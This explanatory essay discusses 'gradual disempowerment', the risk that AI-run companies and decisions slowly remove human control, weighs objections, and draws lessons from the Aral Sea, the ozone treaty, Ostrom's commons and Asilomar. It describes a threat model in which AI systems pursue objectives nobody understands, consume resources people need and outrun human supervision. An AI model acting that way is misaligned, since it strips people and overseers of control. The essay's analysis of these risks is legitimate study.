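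Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, told a story about companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and it soon does most of the managing. Those that hold back lose business. The automated companies trade mostly with one another because they close deals faster that way. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Countries with strict rules relax them or fall behind. People enjoy cheap goods for years, but eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

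In a second version of the story, software replaces engineers before managers, and in a third, banks automate instead of being left behind, but the outcome is the same. Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will usually catch up, but the group still gets there. He concludes that making one company or one AI system safe would not be enough, because competition would lead others to take the same steps.

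Competition alone would not be enough to bring about the story's ending. A company that did what its shareholders wanted would not knowingly use up the oxygen they breathe. It might still do so if its own share of the damage was tiny, like a hotel owner's on the lake, but then governments could intervene as they do with other pollution. Critch therefore adds that nobody fully understands what the companies' software is optimising for, and that people realise the danger only when they can no longer do without the companies. Both additions are possible, but they make the story less likely than it would be if competition were enough.

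### Capital without workers

In Marx's account, capital dominates workers but also depends on their labour. This gives workers some power, because a strike stops production and costs the owner money. If capital no longer depended on labour, a strike would cost the owner nothing. The "mute compulsion" to find an employer would also change, because people without property would still need a wage but nobody would need their work. The economist Joan Robinson remarked in 1962 that the misery of being exploited by capitalists is nothing compared with the misery of not being exploited at all.

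Owners would also need workers less as customers, because automated companies could sell to one another and to wealthy owners instead. The employers in Elster's example would then have less reason to want other firms to pay good wages.

Marx's own theory makes such an economy hard to describe, because he thought that surplus-value comes only from human labour. *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* (Jacobin, 2026) acknowledges that the mass adoption of AI seems at first to be bad news for the labour theory of value. Some Marxists doubt that the need for labour will end. *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology* (Lohmann, 2026) dismisses the idea that companies could reach human-level AI by "scaling" (building ever larger models). The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli has argued that capital cannot make a profit without living labour. But the theory of value can't settle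 whether machines can do a job. Nor does the argument about power depend on that theory, since a company without workers could still sell its products for more than they cost.

In *Vectors for Workers* (2025), Pasquinelli writes that employers automate most where labour is expensive and workers resist. McCormick, for example, used iron-moulding machines to get rid of a union. Organising against AI may therefore give employers another reason to buy it, unless the law or a contract prevents them.

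Gradual disempowerment would pass the four tests as long as people were still carrying it out. Managers, officials and customers would each adopt AI for their own purposes, nobody would want the overall result, each step would encourage the next, and no company or country could stop the process alone. But if AI eventually did nearly all the work and made nearly all the decisions, the process would no longer consist of human actions, so it would fail the first test. It would be more like the fire that Hegel's arsonist started. People could not stop an economy that no longer depended on their work or decisions just by behaving differently, whereas depositors can end a bank run by leaving their money in the bank.

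### Would everybody lose power?

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of AI, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would still own the companies. Suppose an economy produces 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. AI then raises production to 1,000, and wages fall to zero. All the income still goes to people, but only to owners. A 10 percent tax on it would raise 100, more than the 60 that workers used to earn. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people, but not to leave human hands altogether.

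He also asks how the heads of a few governments and AI companies could lose control if their AI systems were honest with them. They would know what was coming and be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power even though AI does what people want is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want. He adds that handing decisions to trustworthy AI might be wise, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

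Ownership may protect people less than Davidson assumes. A shareholder's claim has value only while a state enforces it, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that states would remain responsive. They also cite Beren Millidge's observation that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, even though the landowners started with most of the wealth. Formal authority can also outlast real power. British monarchs still approve every new law, but none has refused since 1708. However, the monarchs fought hard for their powers, and it took a civil war and a revolution, rather than a quiet drift, to break them.

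Davidson has the better case on whether *everybody* would lose power, because Kulveit and colleagues say little about how the last few powerful people would lose theirs. But someone with no savings and no job would be in much the same position whether an AI system or a small group of owners made the decisions.

The economist Tyler Cowen raises two other objections in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). He asks when humans were ever in control, and he sees no reason why AI systems in China and America should collude against people. The second objection doesn't address the argument, since the peasants whose land clearing caused floods didn't collude either. The first is stronger, because nobody has ever controlled the world economy and a person today has hardly any influence over it. But people together have had a good deal of influence because others needed their work, and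 they could lose that influence.

Others question whether the loss would be bad. When Kulveit posted the paper on a discussion forum, Matthew Barnett replied that economic growth often reduces the power of particular groups, as when industrialisation weakened the aristocracy, which few people regret. The comparison is only partly reassuring. Aristocrats lost their privileges to other people and kept the same rights as everyone else, including the chance to earn a living. People could not count on keeping those rights if nobody needed their work.

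### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, dispute an earlier step in the argument. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which changed nearly everything, but slowly. Factory owners at first just replaced their steam engine with one electric motor and gained little. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread only as fast as people can reorganise their work, however fast the models improve.

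They also expect people to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does. Businesses have their own reasons to want this, because uncontrolled systems make expensive mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues think supervision will become too slow. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person can check 100, she sees only 1 percent of them. That may be enough, since tax offices also audit a small share of returns, but it works only if she can recognise a bad decision.

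In *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that large AI models are a social technology, like markets and bureaucracies, rather than intelligent agents. A price condenses what many buyers and sellers know, government statistics condense information about millions of citizens, and a language model condenses what people have written. On this view, it makes more sense to ask who gains and who loses from a new way of organising knowledge than to ask when AI will take over.

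The comparison is only partly reassuring, because markets and bureaucracies aren't agents either, and they have governed people's lives for centuries. AI may still remain dependent on people because, as Farrell and colleagues argue, a model has to learn from what people write. That argument applies less to systems that learn by trial and error on tasks a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a test.

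The media theorist David Berry thinks AI is changing culture profoundly, but he warns against treating computation as an independent force. In *Synthetic media and computational capitalism*, Berry (2025) writes that this history "should not be understood as technological determinism", because technology develops together with social and economic life. One of his examples looks like a small production web. Some people use software to produce endless background music and fake listeners to play it, so that streaming services pay them. By one estimate, up to 10 percent of all streams in 2021 were artificial. No human needs to hear the music. But people set up the scheme, and it would collapse without the money from subscribers and from advertisers who want to reach real listeners.

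In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism. He points out that their feedback loops all make matters worse, and that they describe a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise against AI, perhaps well before it becomes as powerful as they fear, because they respond to what they believe is coming. The charge is somewhat unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and think people can still intervene. But they mostly explain why resistance might fail, and say little about when it would succeed.

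### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to measure whether people are losing influence. Researchers could track the share of GDP that comes from AI, counted separately from labour and capital. They could also track how many major decisions companies leave mainly to AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would be more informative than a count of the firms that use AI, because a company can have AI draft all its letters while people still decide what to send.

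Healthy overall employment would not refute Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They include a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Workers benefit at first because production still depends on tasks that only they can do. Once there are too few of these tasks to employ everyone, workers have to compete with machines on cost.

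The speed of AI research is also a poor measure of who controls it. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI suggests that AI already contributes a good deal to the research, but not that it decides what to work on. A company's staff could remain in control even if AI did most of the research, provided that they set the priorities and could still judge the results.

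## How have people regained control of what they set going?

Marx expected producers who owned their workplaces together to regain control by planning in advance what to make and how to use nature, instead of leaving both to the market. He saw laws limiting working hours as a first step. In an 1864 speech quoted in EconoSpeak (2025), he described the fight over Britain's Ten Hours' Bill as part of a contest between the "blind rule" of supply and demand and "social production controlled by social foresight".

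The Soviet Union planned production on a scale Marx never saw. The Aral Sea is a hard test of his answer because the planners had foresight.

### Planning and the Aral Sea

The Aral Sea lies in the deserts of Central Asia and has no outlet, so it shrinks whenever its two rivers bring less water than evaporates. People had irrigated fields from these rivers for thousands of years. Micklin explains in *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* that this hardly affected the sea until the 1960s, because irrigation also reduced the flooding of the river deltas, where much of the water used to evaporate. Soviet planners then expanded the irrigated land from 5 million hectares in 1960 to about 7.6 million in 1987, much of it for cotton, and these savings could no longer make up for the water taken. The table uses Micklin's figures, and the last column is calculated from them.

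| Year | Level (m) | Area (km²) | Volume (km³) | Average yearly loss since the previous date (km³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 53.4 | 68,000 | 1,090 | |
| 1971 | 51.1 | 60,200 | 925 | 15 |
| 1976 | 48.3 | 55,700 | 763 | 32 |
| 1987 | 40.5 | 41,000 | 374 | 35 |

Irrigation was the main cause of the Aral Sea's loss of water, though dry years in the 1970s made it worse. By the summer of 2014 the sea had 4 percent of its 1960 volume left, according to *The Aral Sea*.

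Planners predicted in the 1950s and 1960s that the Aral Sea would shrink a great deal. Many experts thought this worthwhile, since a cubic metre of water earned far more in a cotton field than in the sea. Some even thought it desirable to use all the water that flowed into the sea. They also assumed that the salt on the dry seabed would form a hard crust. Instead, the wind carried off an estimated 43 million tonnes of salt a year and dropped it on fields and pastures. The fishery, which had supported a reported 60,000 jobs in the 1950s, disappeared. A few scientists had warned of serious harm, but the planners ignored them.

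*Asia's Environments* (2021) points out that planners kept adding acreage even though the losses were obvious by the mid-1960s. They wanted the country to grow all its own cotton and export some, and National Geographic's *A Soviet sea, killed by an obsession with 'white gold'* stresses the importance of fulfilling plans and quotas. Optimism about later remedies probably contributed. EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area* cites a forecast that the sea's level would be 46.3 metres in 1990. The forecast relied on irrigation improvements that nobody made, and the actual level was 38 metres. In the early 1980s planners also seriously considered bringing in water from Siberian rivers, but they dropped the scheme in 1986.

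Planning produced some feedback loops of its own. Irrigation left salt in the soil, and farms used more water to wash it out. As the Aral Sea shrank, the growing season in the northern Amu Darya delta shortened by about ten days, so cotton farms there switched to rice, which usually needs even more water.

Quotas created another feedback loop. Suppose a farm has a target of 100 tonnes and could grow 120. If the manager delivers 120, the planners may make that next year's target, and he will be in trouble after a bad harvest. He therefore delivers 102. The planners never learn how much the farm can grow, so they keep basing targets on past output, which gives managers a reason to keep hiding their capacity. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Officials also overstated output. In the 1980s, investigators found that Uzbek officials had for years reported cotton that nobody had grown.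 Hayek had warned that planners could not collect all the knowledge they needed, and these incentives to misreport made the problem worse.

For a farm manager, the quotas were therefore much like second nature. The shrinking of the sea was not, because one government foresaw it, accepted it and could have stopped it. The failure lay more in what the government chose to use the rivers for than in its ability to control them.

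A Marxist can fairly object that ministries in Moscow were not the associated producers Marx had in mind, since the fishermen had no say. MR Online's *Marx's concept of socialism* accepts that the Soviet-type economies failed and proposes starting again from Marx's critique of capital. But Marx gave few details about how producers would settle conflicts among themselves, and a vote might not have saved the sea. Most of the region's nearly 40 million people depended on irrigated farming and could easily have outvoted the fishing towns.

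Part of the Aral Sea has since recovered. In 2005 Kazakhstan finished a dam that keeps the Syr Darya's water in the small northern basin, and fish and fishermen returned there.

### How governments saved the ozone layer

Refrigerators of the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928 the American chemist Thomas Midgley, who had earlier introduced lead into petrol, and his colleagues found that *chlorofluorocarbons* (CFCs) could replace these gases. Midgley inhaled one of the CFCs in front of an audience and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither toxic nor flammable. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in spray cans, foams and air conditioners.

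CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, but this also means that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to them. They drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Chlorine then destroys ozone, the form of oxygen that shields the Earth from much of that light, in two steps:

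Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

A chlorine atom from a CFC is free again after the reactions that destroy ozone, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans that contained CFCs, and in 1978 the United States banned most of these cans. CFC producers disputed the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and other uses of the chemicals kept growing.

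In 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1970s. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole". Researchers later established that clouds in the very cold polar air speed up ozone destruction. But governments, facing Collingridge's dilemma, acted before they knew as much as they would have liked. They adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, when scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole.

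The first version of the Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required them to stop by 1996 and poorer countries to stop by 2010. The treaty defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not meet its target by moving its factories abroad and importing the CFCs. From 1990 a fund paid poorer countries' extra costs of complying. China and India joined the treaty soon afterwards.

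The Montreal Protocol required its members to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty. Suppose there are ten countries, each would save 2 by staying out, and each member's trade ban costs an outsider 0.5. With three members, an outsider loses 1.5, so it stays out. With five, it loses 2.5, so it does better to join. Each country that joins gives the remaining outsiders a stronger reason to join, which is the same kind of loop that causes lock-in. The protocol is now one of the few treaties that every country has ratified.

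The problem was also easier than the one facing the hotel owners on the lake. American officials estimated in the late 1980s that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, mainly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country followed. The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, therefore had a reason to act alone.

It also helped that only a small number of chemical companies made CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter of them, and that DuPont had prospects of selling the substitutes. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it once a treaty looked probable, so the credible threat of regulation helped create the alternatives that made it affordable.

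Finally, scientists could check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The latest full assessment for the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, from 2022, projects that if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The full version of the next one is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

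The ozone layer is not recovering smoothly. The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest since satellite measurements began in 1979, because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the polar air cold. The physicist Paul Newman estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

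The treaty also has gaps. It exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators expected little to escape and the use to decline. A study in *Nature Communications* found that the use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent escapes, compared with the expected 0.5 percent. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. The 2073 date is hard to compare with WMO's 2040, which a seven-year delay would move only to 2047, so the length of the delay is more useful.

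Some substitutes for CFCs, called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce them too. When its members met in November 2026, they agreed on $695 million for the fund over three years. They also discussed why the air contains more HFC-23 than countries' reports explain, but they could not agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade, the Ozone Secretariat reports. The existing monitoring network is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). This matters because without measurements, nobody might have noticed the illegal CFC-11.

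### Villages that manage without a treaty

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it with extra cows, for the same reason that the hotel owners spoil their lake with cabins. He saw two main remedies, private ownership and government control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) described a third, using cases of fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems whose users made and enforced their own rules, sometimes for centuries.

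One of her cases is Törbel, a Swiss mountain village where families owned their hayfields but shared the summer pasture. A rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the pasture than he could feed over the winter. A family with hay for four cows could send only four, even if it bought more in spring. Anyone could count the cows, and a village official fined those who sent too many. He kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to check. Outsiders who bought land in the village got no right to the pasture unless the villagers granted it.

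Ostrom found eight principles in the arrangements that lasted. Users know who may take what, and from where. The rules suit local conditions, and most of the people they affect can help change them. Monitors are users or answer to users. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences. People can settle disputes cheaply, and the government respects their right to organise. In larger systems, small groups manage their own part within bigger groups.

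Good rules can also make monitoring almost effortless. On canals near Valencia, farmers take water in turn, so the next farmer is already waiting and will notice if the one before takes too long. Ostrom studied failures too. Off Bodrum in Turkey, the government encouraged larger fishing boats in the 1970s, and more and more people entered a fishery that nobody could close to newcomers, until there were too many boats for the fish. A review of 91 later studies by Michael Cox and two colleagues (2010) found good support for the principles, although many of the cases came from researchers who already knew what to look for.

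These principles may not work for the whole planet. The villagers of Törbel could exclude outsiders, but nobody can exclude a country from the atmosphere. The villagers also knew one another and expected their grandchildren to share the same pasture. Ostrom and four colleagues raised such difficulties themselves in 1999. They added that countries must usually consent to a rule before it binds them, so those that want no rule can hold out. They also noted that people can learn from a failed fishery but have only one Earth to experiment with.

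Ostrom later argued that cities, regions and companies, many of which would gain from cleaner air or lower fuel bills, should reduce emissions without waiting for a global agreement. This is good advice, but these local gains won't necessarily add up to the cuts the climate needs. The ozone treaty suggests a more limited way of scaling up her findings, because it too had clear membership, shared monitoring and a say for those bound by its rules.

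### Scientists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying, say, genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Researchers doing the riskier experiments had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

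The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976, and researchers who broke them could lose their funding. Later evidence suggested that the danger was smaller than many had feared, and officials relaxed the rules.

The scientists had advantages that AI companies lacked when they paused in 2026. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public money, and hardly any had products to sell. The scientists also acted before anyone had built an industry on the technique, so they kept control rather than regained it. That control had serious limits, because the meeting did not deal with biological weapons and the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme that used the new methods. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to stop and to start again. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, insisted on more of a say. Their city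 council halted some of Harvard's experiments in 1976, and a panel of ordinary citizens then studied the matter and recommended allowing them with extra precautions.

### Laws that limit markets

Polanyi thought that whole societies regain control in a similar way, through what he called the *double movement*. Governments and businesses extend the market to labour, land and money, and people who suffer from this press for laws to limit it. He pointed out that these people rarely shared a theory. In Victorian Britain, conservatives, liberals and socialists all supported rules on factories, vaccination or public health when they faced a particular problem.

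The Ten Hours Act of 1847 shows how this worked. It limited the working day of women and of young people aged 13 to 18 in textile mills. Mills could hardly run without them, so many men's hours fell as well. John Fielden, who led the campaign in Parliament, owned cotton mills, and the law bound his competitors too. Some owners tried to get round it by staggering workers' hours, which made them hard for inspectors to check. Parliament then fixed the times of day between which women and young people could work. The economist Nassau Senior had warned in 1837 that mills earned their whole net profit in the last hour of the day, but the industry kept growing after the Act.

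Polanyi sometimes wrote as if society protected itself whenever it needed to. That would be the kind of functional explanation Elster criticised, since people who need protection still have to organise to get it. Mill workers had to petition and strike for decades. Countermovements are also not always benign. Polanyi regarded fascism as one response to the failures of the market, and a tariff can protect a few landowners at the expense of everyone who buys bread.

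### Conditions for regaining control

Five conditions recur in the successful cases:

1. People could observe the harm or the risk and trace it to particular actions.
2. A rule covered enough of the participants that those who obeyed it did not lose out to those who did not.
3. Participants had an alternative they could afford, or somebody helped them pay for it.
4. Others could check whether people obeyed, and breaking the rule had a cost.
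5. People who bore the harm, or somebody who took their side, had influence over those who made the decisions.

Since the list comes mostly from successes, it needs checking against failures. Soviet planners met the first four conditions fairly well. They could measure the sea, they controlled all the irrigation, and they could have grown less cotton or repaired leaking canals. But the fifth condition was missing, so the other four did little to help the fishermen.

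Climate change fits the list badly. Scientists understand the harm, and clean alternatives are often affordable. But fossil fuels have far more producers and users than CFCs had, and countries can leave the Paris Agreement, as the United States has, without facing anything like the ozone treaty's trade ban. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the gap between countries' pledges and what their current policies would achieve seems to have narrowed, but largely because the UN no longer counts the American pledge. On current policies, the world could warm by 2.8 °C by 2100.

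The European Union has begun charging a carbon price on imports such as steel and cement, which gives exporters a reason to cut emissions whatever agreements their own governments have signed. Cheap solar panels may do more to loosen carbon lock-in. They save money without any treaty or inspector, so emissions can fall even where the second and fourth conditions do not hold. A process that does not meet every condition on the list may therefore still stop. But cheaper panels will not make anyone pay to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The UN report estimates that returning to 1.5 °C would mean removing about 320 billion tonnes over this century, and countries would still need a way to share the cost.
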